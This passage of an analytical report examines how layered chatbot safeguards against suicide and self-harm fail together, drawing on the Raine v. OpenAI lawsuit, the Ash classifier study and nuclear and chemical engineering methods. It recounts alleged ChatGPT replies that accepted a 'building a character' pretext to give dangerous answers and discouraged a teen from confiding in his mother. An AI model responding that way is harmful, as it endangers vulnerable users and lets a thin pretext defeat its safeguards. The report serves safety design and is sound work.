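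This is first-party evidence that one layer can make up for another's weakness. Anthropic does not report how often the system prompt corrects the behaviour, and the correction may weaken in long conversations, since Kalinich and colleagues found that models lose track of their instructions as a conversation grows. Developers who use Claude without that prompt get the weaker behaviour unless they write their own instructions.

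### The two layers in Ash

Stamatis and colleagues come closest to reporting how two layers behaved in the same real conversations. They call Ash's classifier independent because it has no access to the conversational model's internal state or replies, and because it was trained on real usage. Eckhardt and Lee showed that independence in how layers work and were built does not guarantee that they fail independently.

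The classifier has two steps. A fast model flags anything that might be relevant, and a slower language model then checks the flag before the crisis banner appears. This reduces false alarms, but the banner won't appear if either step misses a risky conversation. Of the 80 risky conversations that the classifier missed, the conversational model also missed three.

Those counts give an upper limit on φ, though not its exact value. Suppose that all 456 judge-identified conversations flagged by the classifier involved a real risk, and that the model gave crisis resources in every one. All the model's misses would then be among the classifier's misses, which is the greatest overlap possible, and φ would be 0.18. Any other assumption about the 456 gives a lower value. As with the strong classifier in Alotaibi and colleagues' stack, φ is low mainly because one layer rarely failed, so the three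 joint misses are more informative than φ.

All three conversations concerned self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the user typed only the letters "SH" at the end of a session. In the other two, Ash gave no helpline number, but it persuaded one user to promise to contact somebody and calmed the other's urge to self-harm. The second of these users left a grateful comment.

All three joint misses also came from the first 10,000 conversations, collected in September 2025. Clinicians reviewed a September conversation that the classifier had missed if the language-model judge had flagged it in at least one of four runs. For the 10,000 from December, the judge had to flag a conversation in at least three runs. The stricter rule saved the clinicians a lot of work. They read 276 conversations from September, of which 45 involved a real risk, and 68 from December, of which 35 did. But the rule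 also removed the ambiguous conversations, where a joint miss is most likely, so the absence of joint misses in December doesn't show that Ash had improved.

### What the companies could count

Unlike tests, company records can show how many people are in danger and what they write. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports in these documents what each of its safeguard layers did in the same dangerous conversations.

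*AI and Suicide Prevention* helps to explain the gap. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, prepared the primer for a workshop in March 2026. The primer found that AI labs were developing safeguards largely in isolation, and that legal sensitivities and competition limited what they shared. The labs hadn't agreed on when to pass a user to human support or how to measure safety over time. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026).

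The primer also notes that the strongest predictor of suicide is past behaviour, especially earlier attempts and self-harm, and that most AI systems don't have that history. The classifier, the model and a human reviewer can therefore all underestimate the risk to a user who has never mentioned an earlier attempt. Better sharing wouldn't supply the missing history, and safety summaries carry forward only what the user has already told ChatGPT.

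A company could produce a joint count from its own logs for the conversations that at least one layer flagged, as long as clinicians confirmed which ones were dangerous. Dangerous conversations that no layer flagged are much harder to count, because someone has to find them first. OpenAI estimates that 0.05 per cent of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, so reviewers would have to read about 200,000 randomly chosen messages to find 100 of them. A language model could narrow the search, as one did for Ash, but clinicians would still need to read a random sample of what it had passed over.

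## What court records of user crises show, layer by layer

A lawsuit can show how each layer handled one person's messages, a detail lost in company statistics that average over many users. The best-documented example is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a high-school student in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for homework, and died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued that August. Their claims include defective design, inadequate warnings and negligence, according to *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025).

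In October 2025 the parents' lawyers, Edelson PC, filed a longer version of the complaint. The *First Amended Complaint* quotes many of Adam's chats and gives scores from OpenAI's moderation system. It is the parents' account, and OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

### The model's replies

By December 2024 Adam was telling ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts. Edelson PC alleges that over the following months ChatGPT responded with sympathy, sometimes mentioned crisis resources, and continued the conversation even when he asked for dangerous information. In March it told him that what he described was suicidal ideation. When he later reported several suicide attempts, it suggested medical attention or other help but kept the conversation going. After he had a difficult talk with his mother, it told him it was wise not to open up to her for now.

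If these excerpts are representative, the model recognised the danger and responded badly, as Grok did in MIRROR-Eval. In one exchange, ChatGPT suggested that Adam might be asking as a writer and offered to help if so. It resisted his next question and gave crisis resources, then answered once he said he was building a character. ChatGPT's clarifying question had given him an excuse it would accept, which an open question about how he was doing would not have done.

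The lawyers also cite OpenAI's published scores for GPT-4o, the model Adam used. It scored 100 per cent on requests for self-harm instructions in single prompts and 73.5 per cent in multi-turn conversations. They conclude that the earlier testing hid a known kind of weakness. Their conclusion would be stronger if the two tests had used equally difficult requests, which the complaint doesn't establish.

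The lawyers call the weakening of safeguards over many turns a distraction, even though the case is often associated with long conversations. They allege that ChatGPT often gave no warning even in a first exchange. Adam's use of ChatGPT escalated gradually, from geometry to a crisis, but by March he was stating his intentions openly. The later conversations were very different from the scripts in which Peart and colleagues scattered a few worrying remarks among everyday requests.

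### What the moderation system flagged

According to Edelson PC, the moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50 per cent and 23 above 90 per cent. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April. A company that acted only on scores above 90 per cent, to limit false alarms, would still have had 23 messages to act on. A high threshold therefore can't explain the whole failure unless it was extremely high.

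The scores may have been produced after Adam's death, although the lawyers present them as a record made in real time. The same figures appeared in the complaint that opened the case, presumably before OpenAI had to hand over any evidence. The family had found the chats on Adam's devices, and the lawyers could have run them through OpenAI's moderation service, which is available to outsiders and which Krishnan and colleagues used to score forum posts. In that case, the scores would show what the classifier could detect, but not that anything at OpenAI detected it at the time.

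The number of flags also doesn't measure how many messages the classifier missed. *News Alert* (2025), a press summary of the amended complaint, reports about 300 chats a day in April, 17 per cent of them containing self-harm language. If a "chat" here means a message, that is about 50 a day, or 350 a week, compared with a little over 20 flags, so the classifier would have flagged well under a tenth of them. The comparison is rough because the summary doesn't define self-harm language and the daily totals may be peaks.

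The account received twenty flags a week, and ChatGPT's memory feature had allegedly recorded that the user was 16. A layer that added up the flags could have detected him using the existing classifier, even if that classifier missed many of his messages.

The complaint also cites OpenAI's documentation that the service detects self-harm content with up to 99.8 per cent accuracy. A classifier that never flagged anything would be more accurate, at 99.95 per cent, based on OpenAI's own estimate of how rare such messages are.

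### Photographs

Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI's image recognition correctly identified injuries in photographs Adam sent in March and early April, but that his last photograph, which showed preparations for a suicide attempt, scored 0 per cent for self-harm risk. This is the clearest detector failure alleged in the complaint. If the moderation service scored the image without the conversation, months of earlier messages could not have raised the score.

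The model did have that context. In the exchange the lawyers quote, it acknowledged what Adam was asking and answered anyway. Two layers failed at the same moment for different reasons, because the image score missed the danger, while the model detected it and still gave an unsafe reply. An engineer who recorded only whether each layer stopped the harm would count this as a joint miss and might look for a shared weakness in detection. The complaint doesn't report how the text classifier scored Adam's messages in that exchange.

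### No interruption and no human review

Edelson PC alleges that no safeguard ended a conversation, notified Adam's parents or required a handover to human help. The lawyers argue that OpenAI had the means to intervene, because ChatGPT refuses to reproduce a copyrighted book and once refused Adam's own request for a picture of a public figure. They also allege that OpenAI could flag messages for human review, but they describe no occasion when a person looked at Adam's messages.

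On conversation-level monitoring, they allege that OpenAI's technology could examine patterns across whole sessions and that such an analysis "would have revealed" the warning signs. This leaves open whether OpenAI ran any such analysis on his account.

The comparison with copyright is not entirely fair, because a person in crisis may feel abandoned if a chatbot ends the conversation, while nobody is hurt when it refuses to print a song lyric. But there were other options. The complaint cites a September 2025 letter in which a group of clinicians recommended that ChatGPT respond to any suicidal statement by explaining that it isn't human and directing the user to a trusted person or a crisis line.

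### The change in instructions

The main addition in the amended complaint concerns OpenAI's guidelines for how ChatGPT should behave, known since 2024 as the Model Spec.

| In force from | OpenAI's guidance on self-harm, as quoted in the complaint |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts it |
| May 2024 | Let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources, and do not change or quit the conversation |
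| February 2025 | Take extra care, try to prevent imminent harm, do not encourage or enable self-harm, and never change or quit the conversation |

Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI relaxed the rules to keep users engaged. According to *News Alert*, this allegation changes the legal theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct.

The quoted passages show OpenAI moving from refusal towards conversation. They give less support to the lawyers' claim that the 2022 rule barred any discussion of suicide, since a chatbot could follow its wording and still talk to someone about feeling hopeless. The February 2025 version also still banned encouraging or enabling self-harm. If the lawyers quote the chats accurately, some of ChatGPT's replies broke even the relaxed rules, so the change can't fully explain those replies. The lawyers answer that an instruction never to leave the conversation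 undercut the ban.

The plaintiffs point out that Adam's daily use rose from under an hour in December to nearly four hours in March. But one person's record isn't enough to separate the effect of the new February instructions from that of a worsening crisis, and the complaint doesn't show when those instructions began to affect the model he was using.

The "imminent" harm standard may have done more damage than the missing refusal. Adam sometimes spoke of a date months away, and a model that checks for imminent harm can find none every night for weeks. If OpenAI's classifiers or reviewers had used the same standard, every layer would have shared the weakness. The complaint doesn't quote any rules for the classifiers or reviewers, so this is a guess.

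### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reported that the company called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. OpenAI said Adam had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. It also said ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, including from "crisis resources and trusted individuals" (Insurance Journal, 2025).

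OpenAI's lawyers also argued that Adam repeatedly disguised his intentions to bypass ChatGPT's warnings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI says he broke its terms of use, which required him to have a parent's permission and forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safety measures. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the response "disturbing" in a statement quoted by PC Gamer and objected that OpenAI was finding fault with Adam.

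OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted selected portions of the chats that needed more context. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal. A December update reported that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed and that the decision was up to the court.

The 100 referrals and the alleged disguises are much more informative about what the safeguards did than the terms of use are, though the terms may matter for liability. OpenAI's rules forbid people from using the chatbot while thinking about harming themselves, which is the use that crisis safeguards exist to handle.

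### A shared blind spot or a signal nobody acts on

Several layers can miss the same danger because they share a blind spot. A danger can also get through when one layer detects it but the system doesn't act on the signal. These failures need different fixes, even though the outcome for the user is the same.

Suppose two classifiers each miss 10 per cent of dangerous conversations, and their misses are independent. At least one of them raises an alarm in 99 per cent of these conversations. But if only one alarm in 20 leads to any action, the safeguards protect the user in just under 5 per cent of cases, and perfect classifiers would raise that only to 5 per cent. The correlation between the classifiers' misses (φ) is zero, so an engineer who studied only that would find nothing wrong. Adding a detector that notices different things can help when the existing ones share a blind spot, but it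 doesn't help if nobody acts on the alarms.

If the family's allegations are true, *Raine* is mostly a case of the second kind. The text classifier missed many messages, perhaps most, but it flagged more than enough to identify the account, and the model's own replies named the danger. Somebody decides what flags should trigger, or neglects to decide, long before any particular user is in danger. The failure is therefore much closer to Reason's idea of a latent condition than to several detectors overlooking the same thing. It is also the real-world equivalent of counting a "review" verdict as a catch when no reviewer exists.

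The relaxed instructions would be another latent condition. They could explain the model's replies but not why the flags got no response, because the classifier kept scoring messages. Both failures may still have the same origin, since a company that has decided its chatbot should never leave a conversation about suicide has little reason to build a system that interrupts one when messages are flagged.

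OpenAI's account supports part of this reading. ChatGPT could hardly have directed Adam to help more than 100 times unless something had recognised the danger about that often, so both sides describe repeated detection. The referrals also show that detection led to some action. But if the true number is close to 100 and every referral followed a flagged message, nearly three-quarters of the flagged messages led to no referral. More seriously, the response apparently never became stronger. A referral is a reasonable first step, but after the fiftieth it should be obvious that referrals aren't enough.

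The claim about disguises instead suggests a blind spot for sympathetic framing. The family's own complaint includes an example, the exchange about building a character. A disguise could explain why ChatGPT answered a particular question, but it explains less well why ChatGPT accepted the disguise despite months of open statements available through its memory feature. OpenAI's explanation will look considerably stronger if the full transcripts show that most of the harmful replies followed a claimed innocent purpose.

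This interpretation also depends on where the moderation scores came from. If the lawyers calculated them afterwards and OpenAI's live classifier wasn't checking for this kind of risk, nobody ignored a signal, because the layer that should have produced one was missing. Hopkins thinks most major accidents happen this way.

Reviewing every user who shows explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent would take a large staff, which is a practical argument for leaving some signals unconnected to human reviewers. There are roughly 1.2 million such users a week, and spending ten minutes on each would take 200,000 hours, or the full working week of 5,000 people. Staff could instead review only some cases, starting with accounts belonging to minors that collect 20 flags a week.

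OpenAI has since started using some of its signals to alert parents and trusted contacts. According to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), the alerts to parents are part of its parental controls, which the amended complaint dismisses as optional and easy to bypass. Because OpenAI later built these alerts, it is hard to argue that they were technically impossible, but this doesn't prove that OpenAI was negligent not to have them earlier.

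### Cases where the pattern differs

In the lawsuits over a shooting in Canada, the warning allegedly got further, reaching OpenAI's leadership. The comparison is imperfect because the danger was to other people. According to Edelson PC (2026), the complaints allege that the leadership overruled a recommendation to notify the police and deactivated the account instead. The shooter then allegedly opened a second account and continued the same conversations. OpenAI has acknowledged that it didn't alert the police, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised publicly.

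According to these allegations, the detection worked and the warning reached people who could act on it. The failures were their decision and an account ban that a user could get around by opening a new account. Policy may explain part of the difference from *Raine*, since OpenAI's August 2025 post described human review for threats to others but not for self-harm.

In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the parties dispute whether there was any usable signal. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI wants the case dismissed, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. If OpenAI could not have known, a better connection between alarms and reviewers would have made no difference.

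Other suits over ChatGPT and mental health focus more on detection. In a petition to have eight of them handled together, the plaintiffs' lawyers allege that ChatGPT often fails to detect acute distress or delusions or to respond to them properly. Several layers may well share a blind spot for delusions. A reply that agrees with a user's false theory may contain nothing about violence or self-harm, so a classifier for those topics would not flag it.

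Similar allegations in different complaints shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The Tech Justice Law Project represents the Raines together with Edelson PC and is one of the two groups behind the petition. The petition credits both groups with the first wrongful-death suit against an AI company, brought in October 2024 over the companion service Character.AI. Lawyers who have developed a theory of how a chatbot causes harm will naturally look for facts that fit it in the next client's chats.

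### The state of the litigation

On 3 February, a San Francisco Superior Court judge joined *Raine* with eleven other cases against OpenAI (*Order Re*, 2026). Adam's father had opposed joining the cases, and OpenAI had supported it. The order paused all twelve cases until a judge was assigned to them. That judge, Ethan Schulman, had approved a joint leadership team for the plaintiffs by August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). On 16 October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old. By early December 2026, no settlement, trial date or ruling on the Raines' claims had become public.

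Even a verdict wouldn't show how often the layers fail. Families sue after someone has been seriously harmed, and usually only if they find the chats. The Raines' lawyers point out that ChatGPT's part in Adam's last months would have stayed hidden if his parents hadn't searched his devices. When a crisis banner or a careful reply helps someone, that person has no reason to sue, so there are no filings to compare with these.

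The litigation could still produce a record that neither side has published. OpenAI may have logs showing, for each of the 377 flagged messages, whether its classifier scored the message at the time, what rule applied to that score, and whether a person saw the message.

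## Engineering rules for keeping layers independent, applied to chatbots

Before a chemical plant or nuclear reactor starts up, engineers must determine which of its safeguards operate independently and whether an alarm leads to an action. Lawyers in *Raine* are asking much the same questions after a death. The engineering standards can't provide failure rates for chatbots, but most of their tests apply to any set of layered safeguards.

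### What counts as a layer

Chemical companies use layer-of-protection analysis, or LOPA, to decide whether a plant has enough safeguards. An analyst takes one cause and one harmful consequence at a time and lists the safeguards between them. According to AIChE's *LOPA*, an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, a safeguard counts only if it meets three conditions:

- It is effective, meaning that it prevents the harm when it works as designed.
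- It is independent of the event that starts the trouble and of the other layers' components.
- It is auditable, so that someone can check it.

The analyst then multiplies the failure probabilities of the safeguards that qualify, so a lenient test would make the plant look much safer than it is.

It is easy to overlook that a safeguard should be independent of the event that starts the accident. When a conversation becomes dangerous gradually, the long run of ordinary messages hides the danger and also weakens the model's trained behaviour. Similarly, the fire at Browns Ferry burned the cables of the systems that should have cooled the reactor.

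Primatech, a safety consultancy, points out that a safeguard can qualify as an independent layer for one hazard but not for another. If a user writes plainly about suicide, a message-level classifier and the model's trained behaviour could both count, and a classifier on the reply might too. The system prompt doesn't count separately, and neither do account-level monitoring and human review if they rely on the same classifier's flags.

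In a gradual conversation, possibly none of the six layers in the table at the start qualifies as independent, because the conversation can weaken each of them. These layers may still catch some cases, but an analyst couldn't multiply their miss rates to estimate how often all six would fail.

AIChE's glossary entry *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)* gives a longer list of attributes that includes management of change. Someone has to control changes to a layer, because earlier test results may no longer apply once it has changed. Chatbot layers change with every new model, and sometimes without notice. For example, a provider answered some of Yang's requests with a different version from the one requested.

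### Finding what the layers share

Preckshot's 1994 *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* gave the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a way to find shared weaknesses in a reactor's digital protection systems without using probabilities. The analyst divides the system into blocks, each small enough that a fault inside it shouldn't spread. For each kind of block, the analyst then supposes that all identical blocks fail at once, in the most harmful credible way, and checks whether the rest of the plant could handle the failure.

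A chatbot company could do this on paper in an afternoon. The answers below describe a typical stack, and a given product may do better.

| Suppose that | Layers that fail together | What might still help |
|---|---|---|
| The newest message looks harmless | Message-level classifiers, and monitoring and review that rely on their flags | The model, which reads the whole conversation |
| The base model misreads the conversation | Trained behaviour, system prompt, any classifier built on the same model | Keyword rules, a helpline that is always on screen |
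| The training data contain few gradual conversations | The model and any classifier trained on similar data | A reviewer with clinical experience |
| The written definition of harm leaves out veiled statements | Classifiers, trained behaviour, reviewers' guidelines, test labels | A friend or relative who knows the person |
| One policy team decides that the chatbot should never interrupt | System prompt, thresholds, rules for acting on flags | An outside auditor |
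| No rule connects an alarm to an action | Every layer that only detects | Whatever the model does in its own reply |

The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides the agency's reviewers, lists identical requirements, identical software and unnoticed interactions among the conditions that leave digital systems open to common-cause failure. Chatbot safeguards have identical requirements when every layer uses the same written definition of harm. The guidance also rules out shared engineering and maintenance tools if a fault in the tool could affect both systems that use it. For a chatbot, such a tool might be one language model that labels the classifier's training data, grades the chatbot's replies and picks the test conversations.

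### Which differences are worth having

Preckshot describes six kinds of diversity: design, equipment, function, people, signals and software. Within each kind, he ranks the differences by how much they help. He ranks fundamentally different designs from one manufacturer above the same design from two manufacturers, since two suppliers may sell the same circuit board under different labels. Two companies could likewise build their guard models from the same open model. Among software differences, he ranks a different programming language last, which agrees with van der Meulen and Revilla's finding that it added little.

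The best way to keep signals independent is to measure different quantities by different physical effects, such as pressure and neutron flux. The weakest option is a second set of similar sensors measuring the same quantity, which for a chatbot would be a second message-level classifier. A layer that read the whole conversation would be better. Tracking hours of use per night would add a still more independent signal because it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of words, though none of the studies described so far tests how well it predicts danger.

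Using a different company ranks first among ways to vary the people who build the layers, and using a different management team ranks second. Both rank above using different programmers because managers control the resources and the culture. But an outside organisation with little experience of the field may make basic mistakes. A crisis charity with no software engineers and a software vendor with no clinicians would both have this problem.

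These rankings are engineering judgement. Preckshot, citing Knight and Leveson, calls the evidence on separately written software very sparse. The NRC warns that a later method for scoring diversity has not been benchmarked and shouldn't be the only justification for a design. Preckshot also insists that diversity cannot replace independence. If two very different systems depend on each other, the analyst has to assume they fail together. This applies to a classifier and a human reviewer who sees only what the classifier has flagged.

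### A checklist and what happened to the valves

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, offers a checklist for estimating the beta factor (β), the share of failures that have a common cause. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2024) counts 37 questions in eight groups, including separation, diversity, complexity, training and environmental testing. The paper criticises the standard for not explaining how it arrived at the score for each answer. In the paper's proposed method, an organisation's safety culture determines the maximum β, which is 10 per cent for a strong culture and 30 per cent for a poor one. These limits also rest on judgement.

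Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, checked such estimates against about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and discussed the failures with the staff. An industry handbook had assumed a β of 5 to 7 per cent for the main groups of equipment, but they estimated 11 to 20 per cent from the records. The standard's checklist can't produce a value above 10 per cent for sensors and valves. Experienced engineers had therefore underestimated common causes by about half, even for equipment they could take apart.

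The value of β depends on how failures are counted. Of 54 dangerous failures in level transmitters, 13 came from three shared events, one of which disabled nine transmitters. One standard formula gives a β of 24 per cent for these data, and another gives 13 per cent. A chatbot company would face a similar choice about how to count failures if one user had the same veiled conversation on thirty nights and every layer missed it each time.

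The checklist is even less suitable for estimating a chatbot's β. Interoperable Europe's *IEC 61508-6:2010*, which summarises the relevant part of the standard, describes the method as being for hardware-related failures. In the example of plain and gradual conversations, a β of 10 per cent would predict a joint miss rate of 0.87 per cent, but the true rate is 3.24 per cent.

Hauge and colleagues offer a more useful explanation of common-cause failures, in which each needs a root cause, such as sand in a pipe, and a coupling factor, such as two similar valves in the same pipe. Engineers can remove either one, but they can't stop external causes such as snow or sea spray, so for those they have to reduce the coupling. Similarly, a chatbot company can't stop people in distress from hinting, changing the subject or asking on behalf of a friend, but it can avoid having every layer judge the same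 message by the same definition.

### Adding a third layer

In the worked example, two layers each miss 2 per cent of plain conversations and 80 per cent of gradual ones, which make up 5 per cent of the total. A company could spend money on a third layer like the first two, a conversation-level layer that misses 20 per cent of each kind of conversation, or retraining one of the existing layers. The table assumes that the layers miss independently within each kind of conversation.

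| Change | Miss rate of the new or retrained layer | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.24% |
| Add a third layer like the first two | 5.9% | 2.56% |
| Add the conversation-level layer | 20% | 0.65% |
| Retrain one layer to miss 20% of gradual conversations | 2.9% | 0.84% |

Adding the conversation-level layer to the stack leaves only a quarter as many joint misses as adding the third copy. But the conversation-level layer looks more than three times as bad by itself, so a buyer who compared the two on a standard test would reject it. Matching its result in the stack using only layers of the original kind would take ten of them.

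The third layer's record on plain conversations hardly matters, because the first two layers catch nearly all of them. Even if it missed every plain conversation, the joint rate would be 0.68 per cent. It would lose its advantage only if it missed about as many gradual conversations as the others do.

### The price in false alarms

If 0.15 per cent of cases are dangerous, in line with OpenAI's estimate for weekly users, a million cases include 1,500 dangerous ones. A layer that wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless cases raises nearly 10,000 false alarms, or about 7 for every dangerous case. Three such layers with independent false alarms raise almost 30,000, or about 20 for every dangerous case.

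The average number of false alarms per catch understates how many the last layer adds for each extra catch. A third layer like the first two adds about 9,800 false alarms and catches 10 more dangerous cases, or around 960 false alarms per extra catch. The conversation-level layer adds the same number of false alarms but catches 39 more cases, or about 250 false alarms per extra catch. It would remain the better choice by this measure until its false-alarm rate reached 3.8 per cent. In Liu and colleagues' test, reading the user's collected messages instead of only the newest one less than doubled the false identifications of suicide risk, so the conversation-level layer might keep its advantage.

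The harm from a false alarm depends on what it triggers. A helpline number briefly irritates a harmless user, while a visit from the police can be frightening and even dangerous. A company could therefore show the helpline after any single alarm and send a case to staff only after two. With the conversation-level layer as the third layer, about 96 per cent of dangerous cases would raise two alarms, as would about 300 harmless cases in a million. The figure for harmless cases is optimistic, because a novelist's questions about suicide could set off every layer at once. The rule also works badly for gradual cases, where it matters most, since only 22 of the 75 among the 1,500 would raise two alarms. An alarm from the conversation-level layer alone should be enough for the chatbot to ask directly how the user is.

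Nuclear reviewers worry about false alarms too, since a safety system that starts up without reason can itself cause an accident. The NRC observes that people normally notice a false start when it happens, whereas a hidden defect can go undetected until the system is needed. Chatbots have the same imbalance. Users complain when a crisis message interrupts their short story, but nobody reports the veiled remark that every layer missed. A company that adjusts its thresholds in response to complaints will therefore tend to raise them.

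The NRC also warns that operators can take longer to correct a partial response with a false sign of success than a complete failure. Grok failed this way in MIRROR-Eval when it replied with both crisis line numbers and harmful sympathy.

### What to add

Conversation-level monitoring is the best-supported safeguard against danger that builds gradually, although the evidence comes mainly from a small test by Liu and colleagues. The monitor should read the user's messages without the chatbot's replies, as in that test, and its designers should expect it to work less well on very long transcripts. OpenAI's safety summaries apply a similar idea across conversations.

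A clinical definition of severity could help connect signals to actions. Each of the four levels that Krishnan and colleagues used corresponds to a response:

| Level | Usual clinical response |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Make resources available |
| Ideation | Talk with the person, plan for safety, arrange follow-up |
| Behaviour | Prompt evaluation, limit access to means, consider more intensive care |
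| Attempt | Emergency care |

With a single yes-or-no flag, a company has to treat everyone it flags as an emergency or risk doing too little for people who are in one. Even with the clinical prompt, a model can rate severe posts as mild. Asking a model to reason step by step made its grading worse on long forum posts and better on short sentences written by a clinician, so it isn't a reliable fix for messy conversations. The clinical definition adds the most when other layers use a different one, because writing it into every layer would only replace one shared definition with another.

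Engineers can test simple fixed rules completely. The NRC allows an applicant to use testing to dismiss a common-cause failure only if the tests cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs. No language model could meet that condition. A rule that depends on whether the account belongs to a minor, whether it collected 20 flags this week and whether staff have already looked at it has eight combinations of inputs, which an engineer could check quickly. Such a rule ensures that someone acts on flags, but it can't produce flags that the classifiers never raised. Keyword rules can raise new flags, and Yang's results with a rule layer and a judge are encouraging, but veiled remarks contain few keywords.

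Human reviewers are the most flexible layer, but they are also the easiest to mistake for an independent one when they see only the conversations that classifiers flag. Under the NRC's guidance, a plant can rely on an operator's action only if tests show that it is feasible and reliable in the time available. The operator's displays and controls must also be unlikely to fail for the same reason as the automatic system. One way to achieve this is to connect them to the equipment downstream of the part that might fail. Similarly, a chatbot's reviewers should get some conversations by a route that bypasses the classifiers, such as a button that lets users ask for a person, or a random sample. If 0.15 per cent of conversations are dangerous, a random sample of a thousand would contain only one or two of them, so it would be useful for measuring the layers but wouldn't rescue many people.

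A trusted contact may know things that the chatbot's safeguards can't detect, such as whether the person has stopped coming to dinner. But if the system alerts the contact only after its classifiers flag a risk, the contact can help with the response without improving detection.

### Filters or a better model

All these options rely on safeguards outside the model. A company could instead improve how the model itself tends to respond when a user may be in danger. In the worked example, if training cut the model's misses on gradual conversations from 80 to 20 per cent, the model alone would miss 2.9 per cent of dangerous conversations, fewer than the two original layers miss together. With the old classifier still in place, the two layers would together miss 0.84 per cent, without the extra false alarms of a third layer.

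An improvement of that size is plausible, given how much Anthropic's scores for longer conversations rose over three models. Those scores, however, measured suitable replies rather than misses. In Ash, the model made up for nearly all of the classifier's known misses, whereas the six weaker safeguards in Alotaibi and colleagues' stack mostly hindered harmless users.

Detection is often adequate, as Grok's results showed. A filter can block a bad reply or replace it with a standard message, but it can't come up with a good question to ask a lonely person.

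The case against relying on a model's dispositions is that the model is a single, unusually changeable layer. A company retrains it every few months for many purposes besides safety, and a new version can do worse than the last, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in simulated conversations about self-harm. Nobody can inspect a model to confirm that a disposition is still there, as they could inspect a valve, so the company must retest the model after each change.

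A company with limited money should probably spend it first on improving the model's behaviour in long conversations, and then on a conversation-level monitor that doesn't share the model's history. In the example, doing both would reduce the joint rate to 0.17 per cent. Another message-level filter would be a much lower priority.

### When an extra layer makes people careless

The calculations assume that adding a third layer doesn't weaken the first two. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, doubted this about nuclear security, and argued in 2004 that adding guards to a site could make it less secure. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) lists his three reasons. The first is common-mode error, where an addition to a complicated system can interact with the rest in unforeseen ways. An extra guard may be working for the thieves, for example. The second is social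 shirking, where guards may leave a problem to their colleagues. The third is overcompensation, where managers who feel safer may take more risks.

All of these could happen at a chatbot company. The product team might release a warmer model because it expects the classifiers to catch any trouble, while the classifier team raises its threshold because it thinks the model handles hints well. Hidden interactions have already appeared in Alotaibi and colleagues' stack, where combining safeguards produced new refusals.

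A little carelessness is enough to cancel the benefit of a third similar layer. If adding it made teams less careful, and each layer's miss rate on gradual conversations rose from 80 to just over 86 per cent, the joint rate would return to 3.24 per cent. The benefit of a different kind of layer, one that works at the conversation level, is much harder to lose. Even if the first two layers missed every gradual conversation, this layer would hold the joint rate to about 1 per cent, provided its own team stayed alert.

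Ghaffarzadegan simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode error. A simulation can show that the mechanism is coherent, but not how often it occurs. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn added further ways for extra guards to do harm, and cited interviews suggesting that some American plants had experienced them after increasing security in response to the September 2001 attacks. But he thought such arguments show only that managers should consider the number of guards carefully, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit. The same applies to adding chatbot safeguards. A company can guard against neglect by making one person responsible for the joint miss rate, so that no team can meet its target by relying on another.

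### Privacy and people who need to talk

Better detection usually requires more surveillance. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that operators may have to analyse conversations to find suicidal users, and may keep sensitive mental health information as a result, which could conflict with their privacy obligations. A message-level classifier can score a message without storing it, but conversation-level monitoring needs the whole exchange, account-level monitoring needs a history, and human review means a stranger reads the conversation. With three independent layers at the rates above, about 20 of every 21 flagged conversations would belong to people who were not in danger, so staff who read them all would mostly be reading fiction or private matters such as a divorce or diagnosis.

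Reporting could also make users less safe. Some people tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts because they are afraid of what a doctor or parent would do. If they expect a report, they may stop mentioning suicide or only hint at it, and the layers would miss conversations they would otherwise catch. None of the studies above measures this effect, so its size is a guess, but it is a good reason to keep the first response mild. An adult who says that life feels pointless should get an attentive reply, a direct question and a helpline number, and should be able to keep talking. A company should explain beforehand what could lead to human review or a call to someone else.

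### What the law requires

California's SB 243 has been in force since January 2026. Its central rule is that companion chatbots may not engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing them from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 300 (Padilla)*, an analysis of a later bill). The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027 operators must also report each year to the state.

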